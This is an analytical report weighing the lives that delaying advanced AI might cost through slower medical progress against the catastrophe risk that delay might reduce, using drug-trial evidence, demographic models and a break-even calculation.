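# The human cost of delaying AI: arguments from faster medical progress

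## The argument that slowing AI costs lives

Many people who work on artificial intelligence expect that AI systems will eventually be able to do the work of medical researchers, faster and in far greater numbers. If that happens, treatments for cancer, dementia and perhaps ageing itself could arrive decades sooner than human scientists alone would find them. Any delay in building such AI would then mean that more people die waiting for those treatments. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, puts current deaths from disease, ageing and other causes at 170,000 a day.

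Writers on the subject usually have in mind artificial general intelligence (AGI), which matches people at nearly all cognitive work, and superintelligence, which far exceeds them. Many who hope such systems will find cures also fear that the systems could escape human control and kill everyone. They disagree about whether to slow AI down and by how much, and people could die if it advances too slowly or too quickly.

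### Two arguments about delay

The argument against slowing down has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Advanced AI would compress decades of medical progress into a few years.
2. The resulting treatments would reach patients and save people who would otherwise die.
3. Delaying advanced AI would delay those treatments by about as long.
4. So delaying advanced AI costs the lives of the people who die in the interval.

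The claim about compressed decades is the acceleration premise, which Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, set out at length in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. The argument also depends on the other two premises, because a drug saves lives only if patients can get it, and a year's delay to AI delays medicine by a year only if medical research has no other way to make up the time.

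Even with every premise granted, the conclusion is only about a cost. A hospital that shuts an operating theatre for a week to trace an infection will lose some patients it might have treated, and it may still be right to shut it. To get from "delay costs lives" to "do not delay", one has to add that delay buys nothing worth the price. People who want to slow AI down deny exactly that, and they have an argument of their own:

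1. Launching AGI or superintelligence, in the sense of deploying it at scale, carries some chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone.
2. Haste raises that chance, and extra time for research and testing lowers it.
3. Lowering the chance saves lives on average, in proportion to the number of people at risk.
4. So delaying the launch saves lives.

A year of delay can lead to more deaths among patients and also reduce the danger AI poses to everyone, in which case the question is which effect is larger. The answer depends partly on what developers do with the year. If they do nothing with it, or if a less careful competitor catches up, just as many patients die and the danger falls little or not at all.

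### From a fable about ageing to a dispute about AI

The idea of counting the deaths for each day of delay predates the current AI industry. *The Fable of the Dragon‑Tyrant* (Bostrom 2002, republished in the *Journal of Medical Ethics* in 2005) describes a kingdom where a dragon demands ten thousand people to eat every evening, and later eighty thousand, then a hundred thousand. The king builds a railway to carry the victims to the dragon's mountain, and his adviser on morality says that being eaten is part of human nature. Some scientists ask for money to build a projectile that could kill the dragon, but their petitions go astray while the king is away hunting tigers and rattlesnakes. He eventually agrees, and the work takes twelve years. After the dragon is killed, the king asks why they didn't start five or ten years earlier, which would have saved millions of people.

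The dragon stands for ageing. In the moral that follows the story, Bostrom points out that if a cure for ageing arrives in 25 years rather than 24, more people than the population of Canada will die in the extra year, about 70 a minute. By this report's arithmetic, that is roughly 100,000 a day, the same as the dragon's final tribute.

Bostrom was criticising complacency far more than caution. He objected to stories that encourage people to accept death and to health budgets spent almost entirely on care and individual diseases. He conceded that scientists disagreed about when ageing might be cured, and even about whether a cure was possible in principle. The fable does not mention AI. The modern argument replaces the projectile with advanced AI, but the analogy is imperfect because no misfire in the story could have wiped out the kingdom, although a stray test missile hits a hospital and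 kills several hundred people.

The fable also contains the case for waiting. A week before the planned launch, the chief scientist tells the king that everything is ready. Firing that night would save 700,000 people, but a miss would set the project back by about four years. After almost an hour's thought, the king sends her back to check everything again. Four years of tribute is about 146 million people, and 700,000 is 0.48% of that, so the week's delay saves lives in expectation if the extra checks cut the chance of a miss by more than about half a percentage point (the report's own calculation). This threshold is the break-even risk reduction, the fall in the probability of disaster needed to offset the lives lost by waiting. On launch day the king applies the same reasoning when he lets a last train deliver its thousand passengers, because stopping it might disturb the dragon before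 the shot.

Two decades later, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen applied the argument to AI in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023). He wrote that medicine is in the stone age compared with what people and machines could achieve together, and that AI could address causes of death such as car crashes, pandemics and friendly fire in war. He held that any slowing of AI would cost lives, and he called deaths that AI could have prevented, had it existed, "a form of murder".

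Andreessen doesn't estimate how many lives would be lost or how soon, and in that passage he gives no weight to the chance that AI itself might kill people. His claim that any slowdown costs lives is also hard to defend, because slowing a system that writes advertising copy doesn't delay a cure. Calling the deaths murder is a further claim, about responsibility. Someone who forcibly stops a surgeon from operating harms the patient, but a scientist who retires a year before finding a cure does not, or not in the same way. A government that orders laboratories to slow down falls somewhere between these two cases, and counting deaths can't settle where.

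A writer at Fortune (2023) responded to the murder claim by asking whether anyone was seriously calling for a slowdown of AI in science and medicine, and by pointing to the lives that AI might end. Both are fair objections, to different parts of the argument. If governments can restrain dangerous systems without restraining medical ones, a slowdown delays few treatments. And if AI may kill on a large scale, any count of the deaths a slowdown causes has to subtract the deaths it prevents.

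The journalist Kelsey Piper (2023) discussed the harm of delay more fully in *The costs of caution*, although she wanted AI to develop more slowly. She began with a tweet by Josh Cason, who had answered calls for a moratorium by asking supporters to think of people with terminal illnesses who could not wait. Piper thought he had a point. She wrote that about 150,000 people die every day, and that sufficiently advanced medicine could in some sense prevent nearly all of those deaths. Five million families a year bury a child under five. Tens of thousands of scientists and engineers work on problems like these, but they are too few to study every useful question. AI that could automate research might supply hundreds of millions of biomedical researchers, each better than the best human, and so increase the present effort more than a thousandfold. Piper reasoned that someone who expected a cure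 for cancer in 2200 should therefore see a good chance of one within years of such AI.

She granted all this, and thought faster AI might be the best chance her grandparents, who were in their nineties, had of living more than a few more years. She still wanted a slowdown, because the risk of a catastrophe with no recovery seemed too high. She added in a footnote that this judgement assumes little progress on building such systems safely, and that she would be optimistic with a lot more time. Her conclusion therefore depends heavily on the claim that more time would make AI safer.

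Piper also noticed that the hopes and fears about AI both rest on the belief that people may be able to build minds that can do everything humans do and much more. This seems right, so someone who thinks AI is too weak to threaten anyone has less reason to expect it to increase medical research a thousandfold.

Readers of *The costs of caution* on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site that reposted the essay, pressed on the medical premises:

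- One observed that scientists designed the COVID vaccine very quickly and that human trials, manufacture and distribution took up most of the time. Another answered that even with years of trials, AGI in 2035 could bring a cure for cancer forward from 2200 to 2040.
- A reader asked why the owners of such AI would care for the poor, given that people already die of diseases with known cures because they cannot pay.
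- Someone suggested slowing only large language models, the technology behind chatbots, and leaving medical AI alone. The reply was that an AI as good with viral genomes as GPT-4 was with language would be a grave danger in itself.

People with a personal stake in faster cures do not always favour faster AI development. One reader had thought about the question while their wife was dying and still favoured caution. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, who gives his age as 58 and so has his own reasons to want faster medicine, calls the case for speed abhorrent in present circumstances.

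### Terms used in the dispute

The expected value of a choice is the average of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. A treatment with a 10% chance of saving 1,000 people saves 100 in expectation. By the same method, cutting the chance that 8 billion people die by one percentage point saves 80 million in expectation (the report's own arithmetic), even though the catastrophe will either happen or not. Comparing patients' deaths with a catastrophe requires a method like this, because the deaths are close to certain and the catastrophe is only possible.

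Mortality hazard is the chance of dying per year, given survival so far. Bostrom uses figures of about 0.05% to 0.08% for healthy people in their early twenties in developed countries. The hazard rises with age, and a full cure for ageing would stop this. When the hazard is constant, average remaining life is one divided by the hazard, so a constant 2.5% a year corresponds to 40 more years.

Moral philosophers disagree about whose lives to count in such calculations. On a person-affecting view, only the interests of people who exist, or who will exist anyway, count. On the impersonal view, all lives count equally, including those that will exist only if humanity survives. Suppose a policy would save 100 patients alive today but prevent the founding of a town where 1,000 people would otherwise have been born next century. On the person-affecting view, the policy is worthwhile, because the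 1,000 people will never exist to lose anything. On the impersonal view, it should be rejected because it loses 1,000 lives to save 100. The same disagreement applies to human extinction, which can be counted either as the death of 8 billion people or as those deaths plus the loss of everyone who would have come after them.

"Slowing down" covers policies that would delay medical progress by very different amounts. Suppose, for illustration, that AI would deliver a cure in ten years at the present pace. A pause is a deliberate, temporary halt, and a six-month pause would move the cure to ten and a half years. Pacing means slowing the growth of frontier AI (the most capable models at a given time) without stopping it. Two years at half speed would lose one year of progress, so the cure would come after eleven years. Under a permanent ban, the AI-made cure would never come, and patients would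 have to rely on whatever medicine could manage without it.

Each policy has advocates. According to the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), more than 30,000 experts signed an open letter demanding a pause. Amodei now argues for pacing. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he does not want companies to halt model training, only to take adequate time to align and safeguard their models. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares call for a global ban under a treaty that Bostrom describes as unlimited in duration. He adds that even they seem to want superintelligence eventually, after a very long delay. Deaths that would accumulate over decades are a serious objection to a ban, but a very weak one to a six-month pause.

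### The quantities that decide it

The dispute sharpened in September 2026, when leaders of AI laboratories proposed slowing down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called for slower growth in capabilities while repeating his belief that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk quickly supported him, according to The Irish Times' *‘I told you so’ will be too late*, while President Trump stressed competition with China. The argument that delay costs lives was now an objection to an actual proposal from people who believe AI could deliver those cures.

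A rough inequality (the report's own simplification) puts the two arguments on one scale. Let *D* be the number of lives that advanced AI would save each year through medicine, and *T* the number of years by which a slowdown delays those treatments. Let *r* be the resulting fall in the probability of catastrophe, and *N* the number of lives that a catastrophe would cost. The slowdown saves more lives than it costs, in expectation, when

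*r* × *N* > *D* × *T*

and the break-even risk reduction is *D* × *T* / *N*.

*D* is the size of the medical gain, measured in deaths prevented. At the top of the range it approaches the total number of deaths today, but it is much smaller if trials, prices or biology limit the treatments. Counting deaths is a crude measure, because the people who die during a delay are older on average than those a catastrophe would kill, and because a cure for ageing would give each survivor far more years than an ordinary drug does.

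*T* need not equal the length of the slowdown. If medical research continues with existing AI, a one-year delay in frontier AI may delay new treatments by only a few months.

The risk removed, *r*, is probably the hardest of the four to estimate, since nobody has observed a catastrophe of this kind or measured how fast safety research lowers its odds. Andreessen and Piper also disagree about *r*, so they could agree on every medical forecast and still reach opposite conclusions. Piper thinks that going slowly makes a catastrophe less likely, while Andreessen counts only the lives lost to delay.

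*N* depends on whose lives count, which forecasting can't settle. It is about 8 billion on a person-affecting view. The impersonal view also includes all the descendants who would never be born if humanity went extinct, and every tenfold increase in *N* makes the risk reduction needed to justify a given delay ten times smaller.

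## How much AI could speed up medicine

The number of lives that advanced AI would save each year, *D* in the inequality, depends on how quickly AI can find treatments and how quickly those treatments reach patients. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei expects the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine to arrive within 5 to 10 years of what he calls powerful AI. He says this is a guess, but he explains his reasoning.

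### AI as a biologist

Amodei uses "powerful AI" to mean a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. It could work alone for days or weeks and run laboratory equipment through a computer. Its developer could run millions of copies, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. The forecast period begins only when such a system exists. In 2024, he thought that could happen as early as 2026 or take much longer.

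Many biologists doubt that AI can help them much, because a program that analyses data can't produce more or better data. Amodei replies that he has in mind an AI that would do a biologist's whole job, not just analyse data. It would decide which experiments to run, direct robots or human technicians as a professor directs graduate students, study the results and invent new methods of measurement.

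The figure of 50 to 100 years comes from Amodei's estimate that roughly one major discovery a year drives more than half of the progress in biology. Most of these discoveries are tools, such as CRISPR (a technique for editing genes), genome sequencing and mRNA vaccines. If AI made such discoveries ten times as often, a century of progress would take a decade.

He thinks the rate could rise that much because a shortage of talent limits it. The same few researchers make many of these discoveries, which suggests skill more than luck. Scientists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise that they could edit genes with it. Many successful projects began as afterthoughts with little funding. Most of the discoveries also don't depend on one another, so AI could pursue many at once.

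These are good reasons to expect some acceleration, but they don't support a factor of ten in particular. The same people may keep making discoveries because an early success brings them money and equipment. The CRISPR example also shows how long it can take to turn an insight into a treatment. Researchers showed in 2012 that CRISPR could cut chosen stretches of DNA, and regulators approved the first treatment made with it in late 2023.

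Amodei himself lists five things that intelligence can't simply overcome:

- Cells and animals grow at their own speed, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones.
- Good data can be missing. Biologists have plenty of measurements, but few that isolate one effect from thousands of others.
- Some systems are too complex or chaotic for anyone to predict far ahead.
- Laws, habits and governments slow things down, including the legal requirements on clinical trials.
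- Physical laws set absolute limits.

Amodei expects AI to find ways around many of these obstacles over time, for example by developing laboratory tests that replace animal experiments. Some delay would remain, because researchers have to run certain experiments several times before they learn what they need. After that delay, they could do a great deal of work in parallel. This is why he is open to the idea of 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years but very sceptical of 100 years of progress in one.

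His forecasts for particular diseases mostly extend existing trends. He expects reliable prevention and treatment of nearly all natural infections, and prevention of Alzheimer's disease, although existing brain damage may be hard to reverse. He thinks cancer deaths and new cases could both fall by 95% or more, and notes that cancer death rates have been falling by about 2% a year. By this report's calculation, at that pace they would be 64% lower after 50 years and 87% lower after 100, and a 95% fall would take almost 150 years. His cancer forecast would therefore require somewhat more than a compressed century of progress at the current rate.

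### From idea to patient

A new drug usually takes 10 to 15 years to go from the choice of a target to approval, according to *Diffusion Models at the Drug Discovery Frontier*, a review of AI methods. Trials in people take a median of 8.3 of those years, and about 7.9% of the drugs that enter them are approved.

The table below breaks the path into steps. The trial figures come from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), as summarised in AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*. The molecule-design comparison comes from *AI Meets IPF*, in which the biotechnology company Insilico Medicine describes its own work.

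| Step | Usual time | Usual failure rate | Does AI shorten it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a target, usually a protein involved in the disease | No standard figure | Mistakes often emerge only in phase 2 | It speeds up the search, with no clear sign yet of better choices |
| Finding a molecule that acts on the target | 2.5 to 4 years from the start of a project | No standard figure | Yes: Insilico Medicine reports an average of 13 months |
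| Tests in cells and animals | Days or weeks for cells, months or more for animals | No standard figure | Only where it can replace an experiment |
| Phase 1: safety and dose, in 20 to 100 people | Several months | About 30% | Not the time, but perhaps the failures |
| Phase 2: signs of benefit, in up to several hundred patients | Several months to 2 years | About 67% | No clear gain so far |
| Phase 3: proof of benefit, in 300 to 3,000 patients | 1 to 4 years | 70% to 75% | Only if the drugs work much better |
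| Approval | About half a year for a current priority review | No standard figure | By months at most |
| Manufacture and access | Months to decades | Varies by country and price | Mostly indirectly |

Suppose a drug takes twelve years to develop, four before trials and eight in them. If AI did all the work before trials instantly, the drug would still take eight years. If trials shrank to one year and nothing else changed, it would take five. So the claim that AI would speed up medicine depends more on shortening trials than on speeding up laboratory work. Faster discovery would still increase the number of new drugs, but the first of them would reach patients only after eight years of trials.

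Amodei grants that bureaucracy slows trials, but he attributes much of the delay to drugs that barely work. The average cancer drug adds a few months of life and has significant side effects, so researchers need huge trials to tell whether it helps. The number of patients needed falls roughly with the square of the effect, so a drug with five times the effect needs about one twenty-fifth as many. Regulators also move faster when the benefit is obvious. They approved the mRNA vaccines for COVID in nine months, and Amodei argues that two months would have been enough. He expects very effective drugs to take about a year from start to finish.

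Fast trials may be realistic for treating people who are already ill and would otherwise get worse within weeks, but they are much less realistic for prevention. The COVID vaccine trials finished quickly partly because so many volunteers were catching the virus. If a pill could stop Alzheimer's disease ten years before symptoms appear, researchers would still need years to find out that it worked, unless they had an early marker that reliably predicts the disease. Cancer trials are already slower than most. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery*, a 2026 review, cites an average of 10.8 years for the three trial phases and a less than 5% chance that a drug gets through all of them.

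Failed drugs also slow progress. At an approval rate of 7.9%, companies put about 13 drugs into trials for each one approved (this report's calculation). AI that picked targets well could therefore help a great deal without shortening any trial. If the share of drugs that pass phase 2 rose from a third to two thirds and nothing else changed, the number of approvals would double.

Amodei is also optimistic about delivery. He thinks new medicines have an unusually good record of reaching people, and he hopes AI will make individually tailored cancer treatment affordable by replacing scarce human expertise. But doctors have been able to cure tuberculosis since the mid-twentieth century, and it still kills more than a million people a year. A year after regulators approved the first COVID vaccines, fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose. AI might help by making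 drugs cheaper or finding versions that need no refrigeration, but governments would still have to pay for clinics and staff.

### What AI-designed drugs have shown so far

The clearest evidence comes from rentosertib, a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease in which scar tissue builds up in the lungs. Existing drugs can slow the disease but not reverse it. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose the target, a protein called TNIK, and then to design a molecule that blocks it. *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* reports that it took about 18 months to go from discovering the target to nominating a candidate drug. A phase 1 trial in 78 healthy people then supported the drug's safety.

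*A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis* (Xu, Ren and colleagues, 2025) reports the phase 2a trial. The researchers randomly assigned 71 patients in China to a placebo or one of three doses for 12 weeks, and neither the patients nor their doctors knew who was getting which. The patients continued their standard medication. According to BiopharmaTrend (2025), forced vital capacity, the volume of air a person can blow out after a full breath, rose by an average of 98.4 mL in patients taking 60 mg once a day and fell by 20.3 mL in those on placebo. Rates of side effects were similar in all groups, and the side effects that most often led patients to stop treatment were liver toxicity and diarrhoea.

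This is promising, and larger doses seemed to work better, as one would expect if the drug works. But each group had only about 18 people, the trial was designed to test safety, and twelve weeks is too short to tell whether patients live longer.

A larger trial is under way. Insilico Medicine's *Insilico Initiates Phase III Clinical Trial for Rentosertib* (2026) describes a phase 3 trial with 320 patients and 52 weeks of treatment. The first patient received a dose in September. The trial's lead investigator, Zuojun Xu, told Insilico Medicine (2026) that approval would come three to four years after the start of phase 3 if conditions were favourable. AIAIAI.FYI notes that the trial registry lists October 2029 as the expected date for the main results, so four years looks more likely than three. If everything goes well, a drug whose design took about 18 months will reach the market around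 2030.

Zasocitinib, a pill for the skin disease psoriasis, is closer to approval. In two phase 3 trials, about 70% of patients taking it had clear or almost clear skin after 16 weeks, compared with 11% to 13% on placebo and about 30% on apremilast, an existing drug (Takeda, 2026). Serious side effects affected 3.0% of patients on zasocitinib and less than 1% on placebo. Takeda expects the FDA's decision in the first quarter of 2027.

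Whether AI discovered zasocitinib is debatable. Nimbus Therapeutics, which found the molecule, used machine learning and physics-based simulation together to assess more than 13,000 compounds for a target that scientists already knew. Nimbus's head of research rejects the description "first AI-approved drug". He also points out that Nimbus identified the compound in 2020, so about seven years will have passed by the time the FDA decides.

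As of October 2026, the FDA had not given full approval to any drug that AI discovered or designed, according to AIAIAI.FYI. At least three candidates that arguably fit that description had reached phase 3 or later. One is GB-0895, an antibody for severe asthma from Generate Biomedicines. The company plans two trials of 786 people each, with results expected in late 2028 or early 2029. None of the three drugs treats cancer, heart disease or dementia.

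Some AI-discovered drugs have failed. A Verge Genomics treatment for the nerve disease ALS got no further than an early trial (Bilodeau, 2026, *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?*). Recursion Pharmaceuticals reported limited benefit from its drug REC-994, and *AI in Drug Discovery* lists further setbacks at Exscientia and BenevolentAI. Most conventional drugs also fail, so these cases are informative only alongside the successes.

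Jayatunga and colleagues made that comparison for 75 compounds that had entered trials since 2015, from the pipelines of more than 100 AI-focused biotechnology companies. *The Omics‐Driven Machine Learning Path to Cost‐Effective Precision Medicine* reports that 21 of the 24 drugs with phase 1 results succeeded, or about 87%. In phase 2, 4 out of 10 succeeded, which is about the industry's normal rate.

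*Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* offers a plausible explanation. Phase 1 mostly tests properties of the molecule, such as its safety and how the body absorbs it, and AI seems to be good at designing molecules with the right properties. Phase 2 tests whether acting on the target helps patients, which depends on understanding the disease. AI companies may also have tended to choose well-studied targets with fewer safety problems, in which case AI deserves less of the credit even in phase 1.

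The samples are too small to support strong conclusions either way. With 4 successes out of 10, the true phase 2 success rate could be from about 12% to 74% (a 95% confidence interval, the report's own calculation). The same method gives 68% to 97% for phase 1, so even that result is barely distinguishable from the FDA's usual 70%. *A Risk-Tiered Validation Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Drug Discovery* adds that companies use the "AI-discovered" label loosely and that many of the results come from the companies' own announcements.

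This evidence counts against the belief that AI is already transforming medicine. It is much weaker evidence against Amodei's forecast, because drugs now in late trials come from the tools of five or more years ago, which designed molecules or ranked targets but could not run a research programme. Trials are slow, so most results for drugs that today's best models help design will arrive in the 2030s.

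### Why curing one disease adds so few years

Even a complete cure for cancer would raise life expectancy less than most people expect, because a 75-year-old who survives cancer still has a high and rising chance of dying of heart disease, a stroke, dementia or pneumonia.

Demographers use life tables to estimate how much curing a disease would lengthen the average life. These tables list the chance of dying at each age and show how long an average person would live at those rates. Demographers subtract the deaths from one disease at every age and calculate the average again. By this method, ending cancer would add only a few years.

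A simple approximation shows why. Among adults, the mortality hazard roughly doubles every eight years. Halving it at every age therefore gives each person the hazard of someone eight years younger, and adds about eight years of life. More generally, if cures prevent a fraction *f* of deaths at every age,

years gained ≈ 8 × log₂(1 / (1 − *f*))

Cancer causes about a fifth of deaths in rich countries, so ending it would add about 2.6 years to life expectancy. Preventing half of all deaths at every age would add 8 years, preventing three quarters would add 16, and preventing 90% would add about 27 (the report's own calculations). These figures assume that people saved from one disease are no frailer than everyone else, so they are probably slightly too high.

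A child who survives malaria may live another 60 or 70 years, so preventing a death from a childhood infection adds far more years of life than preventing one from a disease of old age. Many children die of infections that doctors can already prevent or treat, and better access to that care might save them sooner than new science would.

Curing individual diseases would not be enough to produce large gains in life expectancy for adults. Bostrom includes a modest case in which ageing remains untreated and average remaining life expectancy rises from 40 years to 60. By the formula above, even that would require preventing about 82% of deaths at every age. Doubling life expectancy from 75 to 150 in the same way would require cutting the death rate at every age to less than a six-hundredth of its present level.

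Slowing the rise in the risk of death with age would extend life much more. If the risk doubled every 16 years instead of every eight, starting at age 30, a typical age at death of 85 would become about 124 (the report's own calculation). A treatment for ageing would have to slow the rise in this way, and the most ambitious forecasts depend on such a treatment.

### The dispute over radical life extension

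In *Implausibility of Radical Life Extension in Humans in the Twenty-First Century*, S. Jay Olshansky and colleagues (2024) looked for signs that radical life extension was already under way. They defined it as a rise in life expectancy of about three years per decade, roughly the pace of the twentieth century. They studied death rates from 1990 to 2019 in eight countries with the longest-lived populations, and in Hong Kong and the United States.

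They found that progress had slowed since 1990. Deaths were increasingly concentrated in a narrow range of old ages, where each further reduction in death rates adds less to average lifespan. They judged that no more than about 15% of women and 5% of men were likely to reach 100, and concluded that radical life extension was implausible this century unless medicine could markedly slow biological ageing.

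Amodei's forecast of a lifespan of 150 falls under that exception, so the two sides disagree less about demography than about whether AI can produce such a treatment. Bostrom assumes it can. His main model holds mortality at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years.

Life expectancy almost doubled in the twentieth century, from about 40 to 75, so Amodei considers another doubling in a compressed twenty-first century to be on trend. He is also encouraged by drugs that increase the maximum lifespan of rats by 25% to 50%, and by the fact that some turtles live for 200 years. If people lived to 150, he adds, further advances might arrive fast enough for most people alive today to live as long as they wanted, though he says biology may not allow it.

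The argument from the trend is the weakest of these. Much of the twentieth-century gain came from saving children, as Amodei acknowledges, and that gain can't be repeated. Olshansky and colleagues also found that the trend had been flattening for three decades. Turtles show that an animal's body can last 200 years, but not that a drug could make a human body last that long. The rat experiments are better evidence because they involve treatments, but results in rats often fail to carry over to people.

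Testing is another obstacle, because researchers can't wait a lifetime to learn whether a drug extends life. Amodei therefore thinks that they most need a reliable biological marker of ageing. The marker would have to remain reliable even after companies began designing drugs to improve patients' results on it. Insilico Medicine says that rentosertib lowered biological age on six different "ageing clocks", which estimate a person's age from measurements of the body, but a drug can improve those measurements without lengthening anyone's life.

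Researchers could also count deaths. Suppose a trial enrolled 20,000 people aged 60, with a 1% chance of dying in the first year, and gave half of them a drug that made their risk of dying double every 16 years instead of every eight. After five years, about 625 people would have died in the untreated group and about 560 in the treated group, a difference only just large enough to distinguish from chance (the report's own calculation). Testing a treatment that halved the speed of ageing would therefore take at least five years, and probably more than 20,000 people. Amodei notes that the world might double the human lifespan within his 5-to-10-year timeframe without anyone knowing it yet.

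Olshansky and colleagues make a strong case that existing medicine won't produce radical life extension, but their data can't show what AI might discover. AI may well find a way to slow ageing eventually, but it seems unlikely that a treatment would be discovered, tested and widely used within ten years of powerful AI arriving.

### Three versions of the premise

Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to about 62 million a year. The three estimates below are this report's own calculations of the size of the benefit under stated assumptions, not predictions about which assumptions are right.

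The low version assumes that AI shortens drug discovery by two years and changes nothing else. If medical progress reduces all death rates by 2% a year, as it has for cancer, having each treatment two years early would reduce deaths by about 4%. The middle version assumes that AI compresses 50 years of progress at that rate into ten, that trials remain slow, and that the treatments reach half of the people who need them. Those who get them live about 12 years longer. In the high version, medicine stops ageing and everyone's risk of death falls to about 0.07% a year, Bostrom's figure for healthy young adults. About 6 million people would still die each year, mostly from causes such as accidents.

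| Version | Deaths averted per year at full effect | Years to full effect |
|---|---|---|
| Low: faster discovery only | 2.5 million | 10 to 15, starting now |
| Middle: 50 years of progress, slow trials, unequal access | 20 million | About 20 after powerful AI |
| High: ageing treated, everyone reached | 56 million | About 10 after powerful AI |

In the low and middle versions, these numbers would shrink over time because many of the people saved would die of something else some years later. A pause in frontier AI may also leave the low version largely unaffected, since it requires little more than the tools that drug companies already use.

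The drugs now in trials are consistent with the low version. The middle version needs AI that can direct research, as Amodei describes, and the high version also needs a treatment for ageing that no one has yet shown to work in people. Even a 10% chance of the high version adds 5.6 million deaths a year to an estimate of *D*, more than twice the benefit in the low version.

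## Counting the deaths from a year of delay

Most estimates of the deaths caused by delay start from the number of people who die now. At Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day, this gives 62 million deaths for a year of delay and 31 million for a six-month pause. The true number is probably much lower. The calculations in this section are the report's own unless credited to someone else.

### Why 62 million is a ceiling

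The figure of 62 million is right only if medicine could prevent every death and the treatments reached everyone on the day the AI was launched. Even in the high version of the medical premise, in which everyone gets a treatment for ageing, treatment prevents only 56 million deaths a year and takes about ten years to reach that level.

One also has to assume that medicine would not improve without advanced AI. If ordinary research would have saved a patient anyway, that patient should not be counted among the deaths from the delay.

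Finally, averting a death only postpones it. The tally below counts each patient as one life saved, in the year the treatment saves them. The calculation in years of life also accounts for how long they then live.

### How a delay shifts every later year

Suppose the number of deaths that the new treatments avert each year starts at zero, rises as the treatments spread, and levels off at *D*. A delay of *T* years makes the same rise happen *T* years later.

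If treatments arrive a year late, the delay leads to as many deaths as the treatments would prevent in a year at full effect, not just the few they would prevent in their first year. This is because the world stays a year behind in every year until the treatments reach their full effect. Similarly, someone who starts a career a year late, but gets the same raises and retires on the same date, loses a year of pay at the final salary, which is much more than the starting salary.

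In symbols, let *d*(*t*) be the deaths averted per year, *t* years after the treatments would have begun to arrive without a delay. By year *H*, the undelayed treatments have had *H* years to save people and the delayed ones have had *H* − *T*. The cost of the delay up to year *H* is the difference between the two totals:

cost by year *H* = ∫ *d*(*t*) d*t*, from *t* = *H* − *T* to *t* = *H*

This is the number of deaths that the undelayed treatments would have averted in the last *T* years before *H*. Once the plateau has lasted for *T* years, *d*(*t*) equals *D* throughout that period, so the number of deaths is *D* × *T*, however long the climb took. The same product appears in the inequality that compares the two arguments about delay.

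Suppose, for example, that the treatments roll out steadily over 20 years, that the deaths they avert then level off at 40 million a year, and that the delay is one year.

| Years since treatments would have begun | Deaths averted, no delay (millions) | Deaths averted, one-year delay (millions) | Cost of the delay (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 25 | 16 | 9 |
| 10 | 100 | 81 | 19 |
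| 20 | 400 | 361 | 39 |
| 30 | 800 | 760 | 40 |

Over ten years, the delay costs 19 million lives, less than half of what it costs in the end.

The objection that trials and manufacture, rather than discovery, take up most of the time is correct about medicine, but slow trials only make the deaths from delay come later, without reducing their number in the long run. An obstacle that permanently keeps a treatment from some patients does reduce the number, because it lowers the plateau, and the deaths from delay fall in proportion.

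There are still reasons to give less weight to the later years. Forecasts of medicine 20 years after a launch are much less reliable than forecasts for the first five. And with a slow rollout, more of the people eventually saved by the treatments are not yet born, so a person-affecting view would not count some of them.

### Medical progress without advanced AI

During a delay, researchers go on working. Suppose advanced AI would make medical research *k* times as fast. In a year without it, researchers still do a year's work, which the AI would have done in 1/*k* of a year. So a delay of *T* years to the AI sets the treatments back by

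*T* × (1 − 1/*k*)

If AI would compress 50 years of research into ten, *k* is 5, and a one-year delay sets medicine back by 0.8 years, or a little under ten months. If AI would compress a century of research into ten years, the setback is 0.9 years. If it would only double the speed of research, the setback is six months.

Ordinary progress therefore does little to reduce the estimated deaths from a short delay for anyone who fully accepts the acceleration premise. It makes more difference for people who expect a modest speed-up, whose estimate of *D* is already lower.

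It also limits how many deaths a very long delay could cause. If ordinary medicine would find the same treatments in 50 years that AI would find in ten, even a permanent ban on advanced AI would delay them by at most 40 years. With a plateau of 20 million deaths averted a year, the ban would lead to 800 million additional deaths, and the total would then stop growing even if the ban continued. There is no such limit for treatments that only AI could ever find, which may include a cure for ageing.

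### How much risk a year has to remove

The break-even risk reduction is *D* × *T* / *N*. If only people alive now count, *N* is about 8.2 billion. At the ceiling, a year of delay causes 62 million deaths, which is about 0.76% of *N*. So a year of delay prevents more deaths than it causes, in expectation, if it lowers the probability of a catastrophe that kills everyone by more than 0.76 percentage points, for example from 5% to less than 4.24%.

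The figure is much lower on the more modest assumptions about medicine:

| Assumption about medicine | Deaths averted per year at full effect | Break-even risk reduction per year of delay (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Low: faster discovery only | 2.5 million | 0.03 |
| Middle: 50 years of progress, slow trials, unequal access | 20 million | 0.24 |
| High: ageing treated, everyone reached | 56 million | 0.68 |
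| Ceiling: no deaths at all | 62 million | 0.76 |

These figures are slightly too high, because a launch only helps patients if it goes well. If the launch has a 10% chance of killing everyone, launching earlier has only a 90% chance of saving the patients it could help. The ceiling then falls from 0.76 points to 0.68, or to 0.38 if the chance of catastrophe is 50%.

All of these figures leave out future generations, who would make them far smaller.

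### Counting years of life

Counting years of life gives a different answer from counting deaths, because the people who die in an ordinary year are older than average. If a new treatment gives each patient it saves another 10 years, a year of delay loses 620 million years of life at the ceiling. If extinction would take 40 years from each person alive, it would take 328 billion years in total. The break-even risk reduction is then 0.19 percentage points, a quarter of the figure from counting deaths.

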